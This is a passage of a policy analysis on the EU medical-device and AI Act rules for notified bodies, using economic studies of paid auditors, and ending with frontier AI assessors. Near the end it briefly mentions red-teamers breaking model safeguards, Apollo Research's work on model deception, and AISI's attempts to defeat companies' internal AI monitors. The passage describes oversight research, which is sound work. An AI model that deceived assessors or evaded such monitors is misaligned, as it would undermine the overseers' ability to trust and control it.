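On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the MDR. In *Medical devices*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, Amand-Eeckhout (2026) traces the proposal to the evaluation's finding of unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks. *Notified bodies propose changes to Commission plan for risk-adaptive device surveillance* (Taylor, 2026) explains that notified bodies would review devices periodically, at intervals based on risk, instead of renewing certificates every five years. The European Economic and Social Committee (2026), an advisory body of employers, workers and other groups, welcomed the proposal by 191 votes to none.

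The Commission also wants to end most routine unannounced audits and reserve surprise visits mainly for cases where there is already reason for suspicion. Manufacturers had complained that these audits consume too many resources. Unannounced visits do disrupt factories, and most manufacturers are presumably honest.

A rule based on suspicion works only if the notified body can recognise a suspicious fact. TÜV Rheinland's auditors had such a fact in front of them in PIP's purchase records and missed it. Routine visits offer some protection when assessors miss such signs. They also discourage fraud, because a manufacturer cannot know when the next one will come. The Commission would therefore be relying more on assessors' expertise, which inspectors had found lacking a decade earlier and which nobody has tested directly since.

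Notified bodies objected strongly. About 50 of their experts prepared a joint response in four working groups, which were also open to notified bodies outside the association Team-NB (Team-NB, 2026). In July 2026, notified bodies sent an open letter to members of the Parliament and to the member states. *Medizinprodukte*, a press release from TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, announced the letter. TÜV-Verband's managing director, Joachim Bühler, warned that in many cases safety defects would be discovered only after a suspicion arose or somebody had been hurt.

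The notified bodies have a commercial stake in this, because manufacturers pay for every audit and fewer audits mean less income. The press release openly lists the danger to their economic basis alongside the danger to patients. The objection is also awkward because TÜV Rheinland spent years arguing in court that it had no general duty to visit PIP unannounced. TÜV Rheinland was right about the law at the time, and the notified bodies' concern for patients may still be justified. Their financial interest is a reason to check the argument against the PIP evidence, which supports keeping some routine surprise visits but does not establish how many.

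On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's Committee on Public Health approved its position, which largely kept the Commission's proposal but made certain changes, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. TÜV-Verband responded the same day that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. The law will not change until the Parliament and the member states agree on a final text, so notified bodies must still make surprise visits at least once every five years.

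## Theory and field experiments: assessors paid by those they assess

Notified bodies earn money from the surprise visits they defended in 2026, and TÜV Rheinland earned fees from PIP for more than a decade. An outsider cannot tell how far money influenced the assessor's judgement in either case, because a lenient assessor leaves much the same records as a careless one. To study this influence, some economists have worked out how an assessor would behave if it cared only about its income. Others have changed how auditors get their work and fees, then compared the auditors' reports with independent measurements.

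### When leniency pays

Suppose a notified body has doubts about a client's hip implant. It expects to earn another €250,000 from this client over the next few years, in line with the average fees in the European Commission's evaluation. If it insists on a new clinical study, it thinks there is a 40 per cent chance the client will leave for a competitor. Being strict therefore costs it €100,000 on average.

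Being lenient is also risky. If the implant harms patients and a court or regulator concludes that the body should have stopped it, the body loses €2 million in damages and lost business. At a 3 per cent chance of exposure the expected penalty is €60,000, so leniency is the cheaper choice. At 6 per cent it is €120,000, and strictness is cheaper. The two break even at 5 per cent. In general, leniency pays when

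*q* × *F* > *p* × *L*

where *F* is the client's future fees, *q* the chance that strictness drives the client away, *L* the loss from a bad certificate and *p* the chance of exposure.

The figures are invented, but the formula shows where a regulator can intervene. Making it harder to switch assessors reduces *q*. The queue under the MDR probably had this effect too, since a manufacturer that left its notified body might have waited more than a year for another certificate. Heavier liability raises *L*, although a small firm cannot pay more than it owns. Raising *p* requires people who can recognise a bad certificate, so the financial incentive also depends partly on expertise.

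Delay also weakens the penalty. If exposure comes eight years later and the body discounts future losses by 5 per cent a year, a €2 million loss is worth only about €1.35 million today. A 6 per cent chance of that loss has an expected cost of about €81,000, which makes leniency profitable again. PIP changed its gel in October 2002, and the first French judgment against TÜV Rheinland came eleven years later.

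Nobody at the notified body has to do this sum or decide to lie. A manager may promote reviewers who get on well with clients, and a reviewer may settle each doubtful point in the client's favour.

### How shopping defeats honest assessors

Suppose every notified body is honest, but each misses a particular defect 20 per cent of the time. A manufacturer with a defective implant can apply to one body after another until one approves it. If the bodies' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* bodies misses the defect is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. That is 20 per cent with one body, 49 per cent with three and 67 per cent with five. The implant is therefore more than three times as likely to reach patients with five bodies as with one, even though each body is just as skilled and honest as before.

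This calculation assumes that the manufacturer changes nothing between applications and that each body starts afresh. The MDR weakens the second assumption by requiring manufacturers to disclose earlier refusals. The first assumption fails when a manufacturer fixes the implant after a refusal, which is what the system is meant to achieve.

Errors are unlikely to be fully independent either. Notified bodies work from the same standards and hire from the same companies, so they tend to overlook the same things. If they all missed the same defects, a manufacturer would gain nothing by shopping around, and the chance of approval would stay at 20 per cent however many bodies it tried. Their errors probably overlap only in part. If 10 per cent of defects are invisible to every body, and each body independently misses one in nine of the others, each still misses 20 per cent overall, but the chance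 that at least one of five approves the implant is 50 per cent instead of 67.

But correlated errors make second opinions less useful. If a regulator required approval from three bodies with independent errors, only 0.8 per cent of defective implants would get through. With the partly shared errors just described, about 10 per cent would. The uniform procedures that the Commission adopted in May 2026 may make shopping around less rewarding while also making notified bodies more likely to miss the same defects.

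### Credit ratings

Economists developed much of the theory of shopping to explain credit ratings. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower, or issuer, usually chooses and pays the agency. In 2007 and 2008 many mortgage-based securities with the highest rating collapsed, and critics blamed this arrangement.

Skreta and Veldkamp, in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, showed that ratings can be too high even if every agency is unbiased, because issuers see several ratings and publish only the best. If each rating equals the true value plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point, the best of three will be about 0.85 points too high on average. Errors are small for simple assets, so the agencies nearly agree and issuers gain little from shopping, but the gain is larger for complex assets. In an article for general readers, Skreta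 and Veldkamp used this to explain the timing of the crisis. Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, but the incentive to shop may have stayed weak until assets became complicated enough.

If the same reasoning applies to medical devices, shopping for an assessor should be a minor problem for sticking plasters and a serious one for brain implants, where the evidence is thin and experts disagree. Frontier AI models would be similar to brain implants in this respect.

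*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010; later published in the *Journal of Finance*) also allows the agencies to be dishonest. In its model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and only bad ones can default. The agency receives an imperfect signal of the investment's quality and proposes a rating. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published, so an agency that honestly proposes a bad rating earns nothing. Some investors understand this, while others take ratings at face value.

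An agency that inflates a rating loses its future profits if the investment defaults. It therefore inflates whenever its fee exceeds *e* × *p* × *ρ*, where *e* is the probability that its signal is correct, *p* the probability that a bad investment defaults, and *ρ* the value of its reputation, measured by those future profits. If its signal is right 90 per cent of the time and 20 per cent of bad investments default, the agency will inflate for any fee above 18 per cent of *ρ*. Greater expertise can either discourage or encourage inflation. A more accurate agency is more likely to be caught when it lies, but it can also charge more for lying because trusting investors pay more for what it rates highly.

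Competition between rating agencies can make matters worse. An issuer with one good rating and one bad rating can publish only the good one, and trusting investors will buy too much. Bolton and his co-authors found that a market with two honest agencies produces a smaller total gain than a market with one, because issuers have more chances to hide bad news. Two honest agencies are still better than a single agency that inflates its ratings.

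The model fits notified bodies imperfectly. A hospital is in some ways like a trusting investor, because a certificate from any notified body makes a device legal to sell and the hospital cannot read the file behind it. But notified bodies usually charge whether or not they issue a certificate. Bolton and colleagues recommend that rating agencies charge this way too, and in their model this stops agencies from inflating ratings. They concede that an issuer with regular business to offer can recreate the incentive over time, and the notified body in the example above faces this incentive.

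Paying in advance does not stop issuers from shopping for ratings either, so Bolton and colleagues would also require publication of every rating that an issuer orders. They also point out that an agency has no financial reason to invest in accuracy if it gets its fee regardless of the result and nobody can observe how carefully it works. In their model, the agency's assessments become no more informative than a coin toss, and issuers stop hiring it. The remedy is for a regulator to oversee the agencies' methods, which requires staff who understand them.

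### Whether reputation is enough

Rating agencies and other assessors reply that their business depends on trust. An assessor that approves a dangerous product loses the trust of the public and eventually of its clients, so it has good reason to be strict even when a client threatens to leave.

This argument is reasonable, and the model already includes it as *ρ*. Reputation keeps an agency honest when future profits are large, failures come quickly and observers can tell a lie from an honest mistake. Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can always tell the difference after a default, and call this assumption somewhat extreme. It is even more extreme for implants, because a device may fail ten years after certification, the file is confidential, and French courts took more than a decade to agree that TÜV Rheinland should have noticed PIP's missing gel.

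Patients want a strict assessor, but manufacturers do the hiring, and some will prefer one known for leniency. Evidence from credit ratings suggests that issuers reward leniency. Bolton and colleagues cite Faltin-Traeger's finding that issuers were more likely to return to an agency that had rated their previous deal higher than its rivals had. They also cite Griffin and Tang, who studied securities built from pools of debt. Although the agencies had a great deal of reputation to lose, 98.6 per cent of the top-rated slices failed to meet the agencies' own stated standard for that rating.

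### The Gujarat experiment

The best direct evidence on client-paid fees comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and water, and report to the state's pollution regulator.

The formal rules resembled the MDR's. Auditors needed relevant degrees, the regulator recertified each team every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed false reports could lose its certification. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements.

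Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly assigned 233 to the new arrangement for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

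Under the new arrangement, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

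Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of the plants that still chose their own auditors. Those auditors did not know this would happen, so the researchers could compare the honesty of the two groups.

| | Plant hires the auditor | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Average fee per audit | 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
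| Repeat particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

"Just below" here means between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit. Auditors hired by the plants reported only 7 per cent of particulate readings as over the limit, but 59 per cent of the repeat readings were over it. These auditors apparently wrote down a plausible passing figure instead of measuring. Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit.

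In the second year, fifteen audit firms worked both at plants that had hired them and at plants to which they had been assigned. They reported more pollution at the assigned plants. The firms had the same qualifications and equipment in both places, so a lack of skill cannot explain the false reports. More training would have done little, because the auditors already knew how to take readings but had no incentive to do so.

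About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues arranged an independent survey of pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new arrangement. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants that had hired their own auditors. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

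The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The reductions in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, probably because honest reports about them were likely to lead to serious punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

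The researchers estimated the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at about $7,300, but warned that both figures rest on strong assumptions. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might have begun to collude with the people checking them.

### Why no single element can take the credit

Duflo and colleagues introduced assignment, central payment and repeat readings together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Their 473 plants were too few to test every element separately.

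They also had reason to think that each element would work poorly alone. Without checks, an auditor could keep a higher fee or pass it back to the plant as a discount. Central payment would not stop plants from shopping for lenient auditors if they could still choose them. Repeat readings would put some pressure on auditors, but a reputation for leniency would still win them clients. An auditor assigned at random but paid only 15,000 rupees could not afford to do the measurements.

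There are some hints about the effects of individual parts of the new arrangement. Reported pollution at plants under it had been falling gradually, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began receiving a bonus for accuracy. That suggests the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, and something else may have changed that season. Another comparison suggests that at plants still hiring their own auditors, auditors became more accurate after a recent repeat reading there. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

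A government that only moved payment into a central fund could not expect the 80 per cent reduction, because it would have adopted just one of the four elements, and probably not the one that is most effective alone.

### Factory audits: who pays and who looks

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied a market in which both the auditors' training and the source of their fees varied. Clothing, toy and electronics brands hire auditors to check their suppliers' factories for child labour, excessive hours, blocked fire exits and similar violations. One of the world's largest auditing companies gave the researchers its records of 16,795 audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

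The researchers compared audits of the same factory at different times to remove the effect of lasting differences between good and bad factories. They also adjusted for the number of auditors, the year, earlier audits and other factors. The average audit found 6.5 violations. When the factory or its agent paid for the audit, rather than the brand, auditors found 8 per cent fewer, or 5.9.

This effect is much smaller than the one in Gujarat. That may be because brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid usually had little opportunity to choose a lenient auditor. If so, a factory paying its auditor may do limited harm by itself and much more when the factory also chooses the auditor. But the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish this, and Short and her co-authors had no repeat readings to identify false reports.

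The auditors' backgrounds mattered about as much as the source of payment. Each extra in-house training course taken by the best-trained member of a team was associated with 0.14 more violations found. By that estimate, a little over four courses would offset the effect of having the factory pay. More experienced teams also found more violations, though each extra year of experience added less. Having a team member with a graduate degree made no statistically significant difference.

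The courses covered practical matters such as interpreting national labour law and spotting manipulated payrolls. This is close to the skill that TÜV Rheinland's auditors lacked at PIP. The MDR's staffing rules rely heavily on degrees and years of employment. The factory audits give some support for requiring years of employment but little for requiring degrees. But nearly all the auditors already had a first degree, so the data cannot show whether having one matters.

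Teams with a member who had audited the factory before found 4 per cent fewer violations. A returning auditor may have grown friendly with the managers, or may keep looking where there were problems last time. Either explanation supports the MDR's rule on rotating lead auditors. Teams that included women found 5 to 7 per cent more violations than all-male teams. Unannounced audits found slightly more than announced ones, but the difference could have been due to chance. That is weak evidence for the notified bodies' defence of surprise visits, though a fraud like PIP's is not the kind of violation these auditors were counting.

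An inexperienced or pedantic auditor may write up trivial faults, so reporting more violations does not always mean a better audit. Short and colleagues also analysed existing records rather than running an experiment. The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, which makes serious bias less likely, but the researchers could not rule it out and called for randomised trials.

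### From smoke to implants and AI models

In Gujarat, a second team could visit the same chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutant in the same way. The law set a numerical limit, so a reading was either above or below it. The repeatable measurements and clear limit made it possible to catch false reports, pay for accuracy and show that the new arrangement worked.

Parts of a device assessment resemble this. A laboratory can check an implant's filling against the approved gel, and an accountant can repeat the comparison of gel purchases with output. But much of the work requires judgment, such as deciding whether a study of 31 patients is enough evidence for a heart valve, and no instrument can give the right answer. When two reviewers disagree, one may have been too lenient with the client, or both may be competent and honest. If a regulator paid assessors for agreeing with a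 second reviewer, they might only learn to predict what second reviewers usually say.

The same division exists in frontier AI. A second team can check a score on a fixed set of questions by running them again on the same version of the model. It is much harder to check a report that determined users could not get the model to help them build a weapon. If a more skilled team gets that help a month later, the first team may have hidden the same result, but it more likely lacked the skill to produce it.

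Payment reform can only change how assessors use the ability they have. Suppose an assessor detects half of a product's serious faults and, to protect its fees, reports 60 per cent of those. It then reports 30 per cent of all the serious faults, and perfect incentives would raise this only to 50 per cent. In Gujarat the limit was close to 100 per cent because any trained auditor with working equipment could find an illegal reading, which is why changing the incentives achieved so much. Ten of the 14 notified bodies in the 2012 undercover test raised no concern about a hip that shed toxic metal, which suggests that their limit was much lower.

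Fees and skill affect each other. The market price for an audit was too low for many of Gujarat's auditors to take all the required measurements, so the higher fee also paid for work they had apparently been skipping. An assessor of implants or AI models might similarly use a guaranteed fee to hire specialists. Judging by the credit-rating model, the assessor might also keep the money unless someone competent checks its methods.

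Random assignment would be harder to copy for medical devices. Gujarat had 34 audit firms in the second year, and any of them could assess a textile plant. Few notified bodies are qualified to assess powered implants, so a random draw among all of them would often pick an unqualified one. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. The same applies to frontier AI, so anyone designing one of the payment schemes for AI assessors discussed later would have to decide how much familiarity to give up for independence.

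An honest report is also of little use unless someone who reads it has the power to act on it. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, and the factories that reduced their pollution were the ones most likely to face that penalty. Where outside assessment of an AI model is voluntary and no authority can delay its release, better-paid and more honest assessors might produce more accurate reports without making the model any safer.

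## Official records: notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 bars companies from selling a high-risk AI system in Europe until it has passed a conformity assessment. For most of the uses the Act lists, the company does the assessment itself, and notified bodies do the rest. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act, partly because member states had been slow to set up the system of assessors.

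### Which systems need a notified body

*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a system can count as high-risk. The first covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product already needs third-party assessment under its own law, such as the MDR. The second covers uses listed in an annex to the Act, including recruitment, education and law enforcement.

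| Kind of AI | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | Usually a notified body, under the product's own law | August 2028 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider if it fully applies harmonised standards, otherwise a notified body | December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as recruitment | The provider | December 2027 |
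| General-purpose models | Nobody, under this procedure | August 2025 (separate duties) |

Harmonised standards are European technical standards that companies can follow to show that they comply with the law. Until these standards exist, the provider of a biometric system (the company that develops it and sells it under its own name) must use a notified body, so delays in the standards increase the demand for assessors.

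General-purpose models fall outside the procedure because the Act classifies systems by their intended use. A model that can write code, translate and answer medical questions has no single intended use to assess. The Act gives its developer separate duties, which for the riskiest models include evaluations, adversarial testing and incident reports (Brinsa, 2026, *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*). The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, but a developer of frontier AI doesn't need a certificate from a notified body before releasing a model.

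A notified body may still encounter such a model inside another company's product. If a manufacturer builds a diagnostic device on a general-purpose model, the body assesses the device. The model's supplier must agree in writing to provide the information and technical access the manufacturer needs to comply. The body's knowledge of the model therefore depends on what the manufacturer obtained from the supplier.

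Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's national accreditation body, criticise the AI Act's link to product law because exemptions in that law carry over to AI. Under the MDR, custom-made devices need no notified body unless they are Class III implants. AI in the exempt devices is therefore not high-risk under the Act, even if it is custom software whose errors could lead to a patient's death.

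### What the Act requires of assessors

Article 31 of the Act requires a notified body to be independent of the providers it assesses and to have permanently available staff who know the relevant kinds of AI and data. The MDR has similar rules on independence, and under both laws the company being assessed pays the notified body. Unlike the AI Act, the MDR also specifies how many years of relevant experience each kind of assessor must have.

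The Act is stricter about testing than the MDD was. A notified body must examine the provider's training and test data and, where appropriate, carry out adequate tests itself. The Commission's draft amendments would have dropped these checks for AI in regulated products. Jacobs and colleagues objected that a body could then approve a provider's organisation without assessing the AI system. The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, kept the checks and added an audit of the provider's quality system. For AI in medical devices, the assessment therefore combines the three checks described at the start: auditing the company, reading the file and testing the product.

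The regulation also introduced 22 codes that define what each body may assess. Eleven refer to product laws, three to kinds of biometric system and eight to technologies. Conventional machine learning has five technology codes, divided mostly by type of data, such as text or images. Generative AI has a single code, which also covers every system built on a general-purpose model. Agentic AI shares a code with all other emerging technologies. A body could qualify for the generative AI code by showing it can assess a program that drafts medical reports, yet know little about one that clones voices. The codes are currently least precise for the technology closest to frontier AI, though the Commission can add more later.

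### Slow designation

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their national authorities, including the designating authorities. A week before the deadline, most were behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, counted nine member states that had named both their designating authority and the authority that polices products on sale. Twelve had done part of this and six had named neither. Brinsa reports that the Commission's list still had gaps in September.

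Some certifiers had started preparing anyway. In March 2026 BSI, a certification group and medical-device notified body, announced a temporary Dutch accreditation to assess biometric AI (BSI, 2026). Its competitor DEKRA had already announced one. Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* reported DEKRA's claim to be the first officially authorised assessor, but that claim overstates what accreditation allows. Accreditation formally recognises competence, but a body must also be designated under the Act before it may carry out these conformity assessments.

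The two announcements are evidence that two bodies have been accredited, but not that any has been designated. The European Commission's *Article 35*, a page on its help site for the Act, sets out the Commission's duty to publish a list of designated bodies and what each may assess. The number of bodies designated for medical devices was probably still zero in mid-2026, because the association Team-NB said designation could not begin until the EU and the member states had adopted further rules. It thought this might happen in early 2027.

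Team-NB warned the Commission in October 2025 that too few assessors could "massively hinder" the application of the Act (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). It wanted authorities to reuse existing designations and avoid overly detailed staff qualifications, and it asked for compensation for its members' rising costs. Those requests would save its members money, but other evidence also points to a shortage. The moderator of a 2025 conference panel said that only 20 of Team-NB's 44 members were interested in an AI Act designation (RAPS, *Euro Convergence*). On the same panel, BSI's head of AI regulation said that data scientists and machine-learning experts were expensive and hard for everyone to hire. TÜV SÜD was hiring AI specialists and then teaching them about medical devices.

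### What changed in July 2026

The regulation postponed the rules for listed uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Its stated reasons are delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. Systems already on sale by those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. A manufacturer that launches a device in July 2028 can therefore avoid the new assessment for years if it makes no significant design changes.

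The regulation also made designation easier for existing notified bodies. They can submit documents from earlier designations to support an application under the AI Act, and one AI Act designation covers all the product laws under which they already work. A body can also file a single application under the AI Act and a product law, but only if the product law allows it. BSI (2026) pointed out in its comments on the draft that the MDR did not allow this. Unless the MDR changes, the single application may not help the bodies that assess medical devices.

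The time saved could be substantial. If designation begins in February 2027, about 550 days will remain before the rules for products apply. Even the most recent designation under the MDR took longer than that, and manufacturers then had to wait for their certificates. Designating every body from scratch would almost certainly create a queue like the MDR's.

In the meantime, existing notified bodies may assess AI in the products they already cover, on two conditions. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, and an authority must already have checked their independence and their staff's competence against certain requirements of the Act. BSI doubted that the competence check could work, because authorities had assessed device bodies for their knowledge of devices, before the AI Act existed. Few bodies may qualify if authorities read this condition strictly, but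 a loose reading would mean assuming the expertise that authorities are supposed to verify.

According to the regulation's preamble, this interim power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would lapse about six months before the rules for products apply. The binding text does not specify whether a body can continue while its application is pending.

Team-NB's best argument for reuse is that its members already certify devices containing AI under official supervision. That experience is useful, but their certificates don't show how many faults they missed. A reviewer who understands pacemaker batteries may not notice that a diagnostic program was trained on images from only one type of scanner. The undercover hip test is another reason for caution, because notified bodies know hip implants far better than they know AI.

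BSI proposed treating the new designation as an extension of an existing one. Authorities would accept earlier evidence of independence and sound procedures, and examine only whether the body can assess AI, including its data. This division is sensible because taking on a new technology changes the expertise a body needs but not its ownership. It would also give established bodies such as BSI an advantage over a new firm of AI specialists, which would have to prove everything, and it relies on authorities being able to judge AI expertise. Under the single application, the authority that already supervises a body's work on devices will normally judge its work on AI too, and it may be just as short of specialists.

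### Medical devices that contain AI

Until August 2028, notified bodies assess AI in medical devices under the MDR alone. After that, the AI Act's requirements will apply directly to devices that need a notified body, and one body will check devices against both sets of rules in a single procedure. The Commission may exempt devices from particular AI Act requirements where the MDR protects people at least as well, and has until August 2027 to specify these cases.

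This could still change. The Act lists product laws in two sections. Its requirements apply directly to products in Section A, but take effect for those in Section B only once the EU has written equivalents into the product's own law. According to BSI, the idea of moving medical devices to Section B came from the discussions on revising the MDR. In July 2026 the EU moved machinery to Section B but kept devices in Section A. The MDR revision is still under negotiation, so the idea of moving devices could return.

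Supporters of simpler rules argue that two overlapping laws create more work for small manufacturers and for notified bodies that are already stretched. Citeline's *Europe's 'Regulatory Lasagna'* reports that a lawyer made this case at an industry conference. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports that a panel in 2026 also called for a more streamlined framework for AI in healthcare products. If devices were in Section B, their notified bodies might also not need a second designation, which Team-NB fears may now be unavoidable.

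BSI opposed the move, arguing that it would leave more to later Commission amendments, risk different rules for different products, and reduce the role of notified bodies. BSI also has a commercial interest in keeping that role. Team-NB, whose members have a similar interest, thought the choice made little difference to developers, because the EU would have copied the AI Act's requirements into the MDR anyway.

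The choice may matter more for assessors. If devices stay in Section A, a notified body must eventually show an authority that it can assess the relevant kind of AI. If they move to Section B, any such requirement would depend on what the EU wrote into the MDR, whose present staffing rules concern devices. Keeping devices in Section A therefore offers better protection against inexpert assessors, if enough bodies obtain designation in time. If they don't, patients may have to wait for useful devices, or the EU may postpone the rules again.

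### Notified bodies and general-purpose AI

The Commission's draft made the AI Office responsible for assessing certain high-risk systems built on general-purpose models, with a provision that the Commission "may entrust" the work to notified bodies. BSI also argued that notified bodies should routinely do the technical assessments, leaving the AI Office to coordinate and enforce.

The final regulation uses the words "shall entrust", which gives BSI much of what it asked for, but the provision covers only systems whose provider or its corporate group developed the underlying model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. It applies only where the Act already requires a third-party assessment. For systems built on the provider's or group's own model, it also excludes regulated products such as medical devices. The main example would be a developer that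 turned its own model into an emotion-recognition service, and the model itself would still need no certificate.

In an unusual arrangement, the provider applies to the Commission and pays the notified body directly, but the body acts on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission can end its task immediately if it performs badly. If the Commission also chooses the body, the provider cannot pick a lenient one, and the body has less reason to please the provider. Most of this benefit would disappear if the Commission simply accepted the provider's preferred assessor. BSI had asked for clear selection criteria, but the regulation contains none.

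BSI sells these assessments and would gain from a larger role, but its argument about capacity is still reasonable. The EU's AI evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is about half the average number of assessors at a device notified body, and the unit has to deal with the most capable models in the world.

It is less clear what expertise notified bodies could offer for the models themselves. BSI has audited companies for three decades, runs a service that tests algorithms and datasets, and is accredited for biometric systems. This experience is relevant to checking whether a developer follows its own safety procedures, or whether a face-recognition system makes more errors for some groups than for others. It does not show that BSI could find out whether a model can break into a company's network or help somebody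 make a biological weapon, which takes specialists in cybersecurity and biology as well as in AI. A notified body could demonstrate such skill by taking the planted-fault test suggested earlier and publishing the results.

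## Observation: the staff, access and time of frontier AI assessors

Developers of frontier AI can release a model without a notified body's certificate, but several of them let government institutes and small specialist organisations test some of their models first. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes these assessors and their working conditions as of January 2026. Its headcounts come from public information, but much of the rest relies on its contributors' direct experience where they found no published source. Some of the contributors work for METR and Apollo Research, two of the assessors it describes, and the paper argues for much more outside auditing. These contributors know the work at first hand, but they also have a reason to stress how difficult its conditions are.

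### Who the assessors are

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best documented frontier AI assessor. It was founded in 2023 and is a directorate of a government department. Its technical team had just over 30 researchers in May 2024, according to its progress report. By January 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million, nearly two years of funding at the earlier rate.

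| Assessor | Kind | Staff | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government | Over 100 technical staff (January 2026) | Cyber, chemical and biological risks, safeguards, alignment |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Government | Substantially fewer resources than AISI (January 2026) | Tests before and after release, some of them with AISI |
| EU AI Office, evaluation unit | Regulator | 36 (July 2026) | Evaluating the most capable models |
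| METR | Non-profit | About 21 to 50 (January 2026) | Capabilities, reviews of developers' risk reports |
| Apollo Research | Non-profit | About 15 to 20 (January 2026) | Deception by models |

Several other organisations are more specialised. SecureBio assesses biological risks, Irregular tests models' hacking ability, and Transluce focuses on examining models' internal workings. FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs try to break models' safeguards. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people evaluate the safety of frontier AI full time, whereas Europe's device notified bodies have roughly 3,500 assessors.

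Pay is one obstacle to hiring more staff. Government agencies often cannot match private salaries or keep specialists, a problem Brundage and colleagues identify in the history of aviation safety. AISI nevertheless more than tripled its technical staff in about 20 months, so a public assessor can recruit in this market if it has enough money and interesting work. Headcount doesn't show how many of its best people later left for the companies they had tested.

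Private assessors generally rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers. Brundage and colleagues do not break this mix down by organisation, so their account does not show which assessors depend most on the companies they test. AISI has public funding, but the British government also has financial ties to developers. According to HM Treasury, OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in model credits to a new government biosecurity laboratory, which is separate from AISI. Still, a government that accepts support on this scale may find it awkward when AISI criticises one of the donors.

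### What assessors are allowed to see

An assessor with "black-box" access can send a model inputs and read its outputs. "Gray-box" access also reveals part of the process in between, such as the reasoning text that many models write before they answer. "White-box" access lets the assessor examine the whole model, including its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Brundage and colleagues add a fourth kind, "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, internal documents and versions of the model that do not refuse dangerous requests.

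Most outside assessors get black-box access, often through the same interface as paying customers. AISI, CAISI, METR and Apollo Research have had more. Some developers have shown them reasoning text and unpublished documents, let them test versions without the usual refusals, and in one case arranged an interview with an employee. Assessors almost never see training data or the inside of a model. Device notified bodies had much wider rights of access, but those rights achieved little in the PIP case because nobody used them well.

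Even black-box tests can go wrong for mundane reasons. Brundage and colleagues report that developers sometimes update a model during an evaluation, or switch to a weaker version when their computers are overloaded, without telling the assessor. Limits on requests can also be so low that a test takes far too long. These complaints come from people who do the testing, and developers might describe the events differently. If the testers are right, an assessor can finish its work without knowing exactly which model it assessed, the same uncertainty that PIP created deliberately when it changed its gel.

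Access has since become deeper in some cases. In July 2026 AISI described its attempts to defeat the internal monitors of frontier AI companies. This work tests the companies' own controls, whereas most earlier assessments covered only the model.

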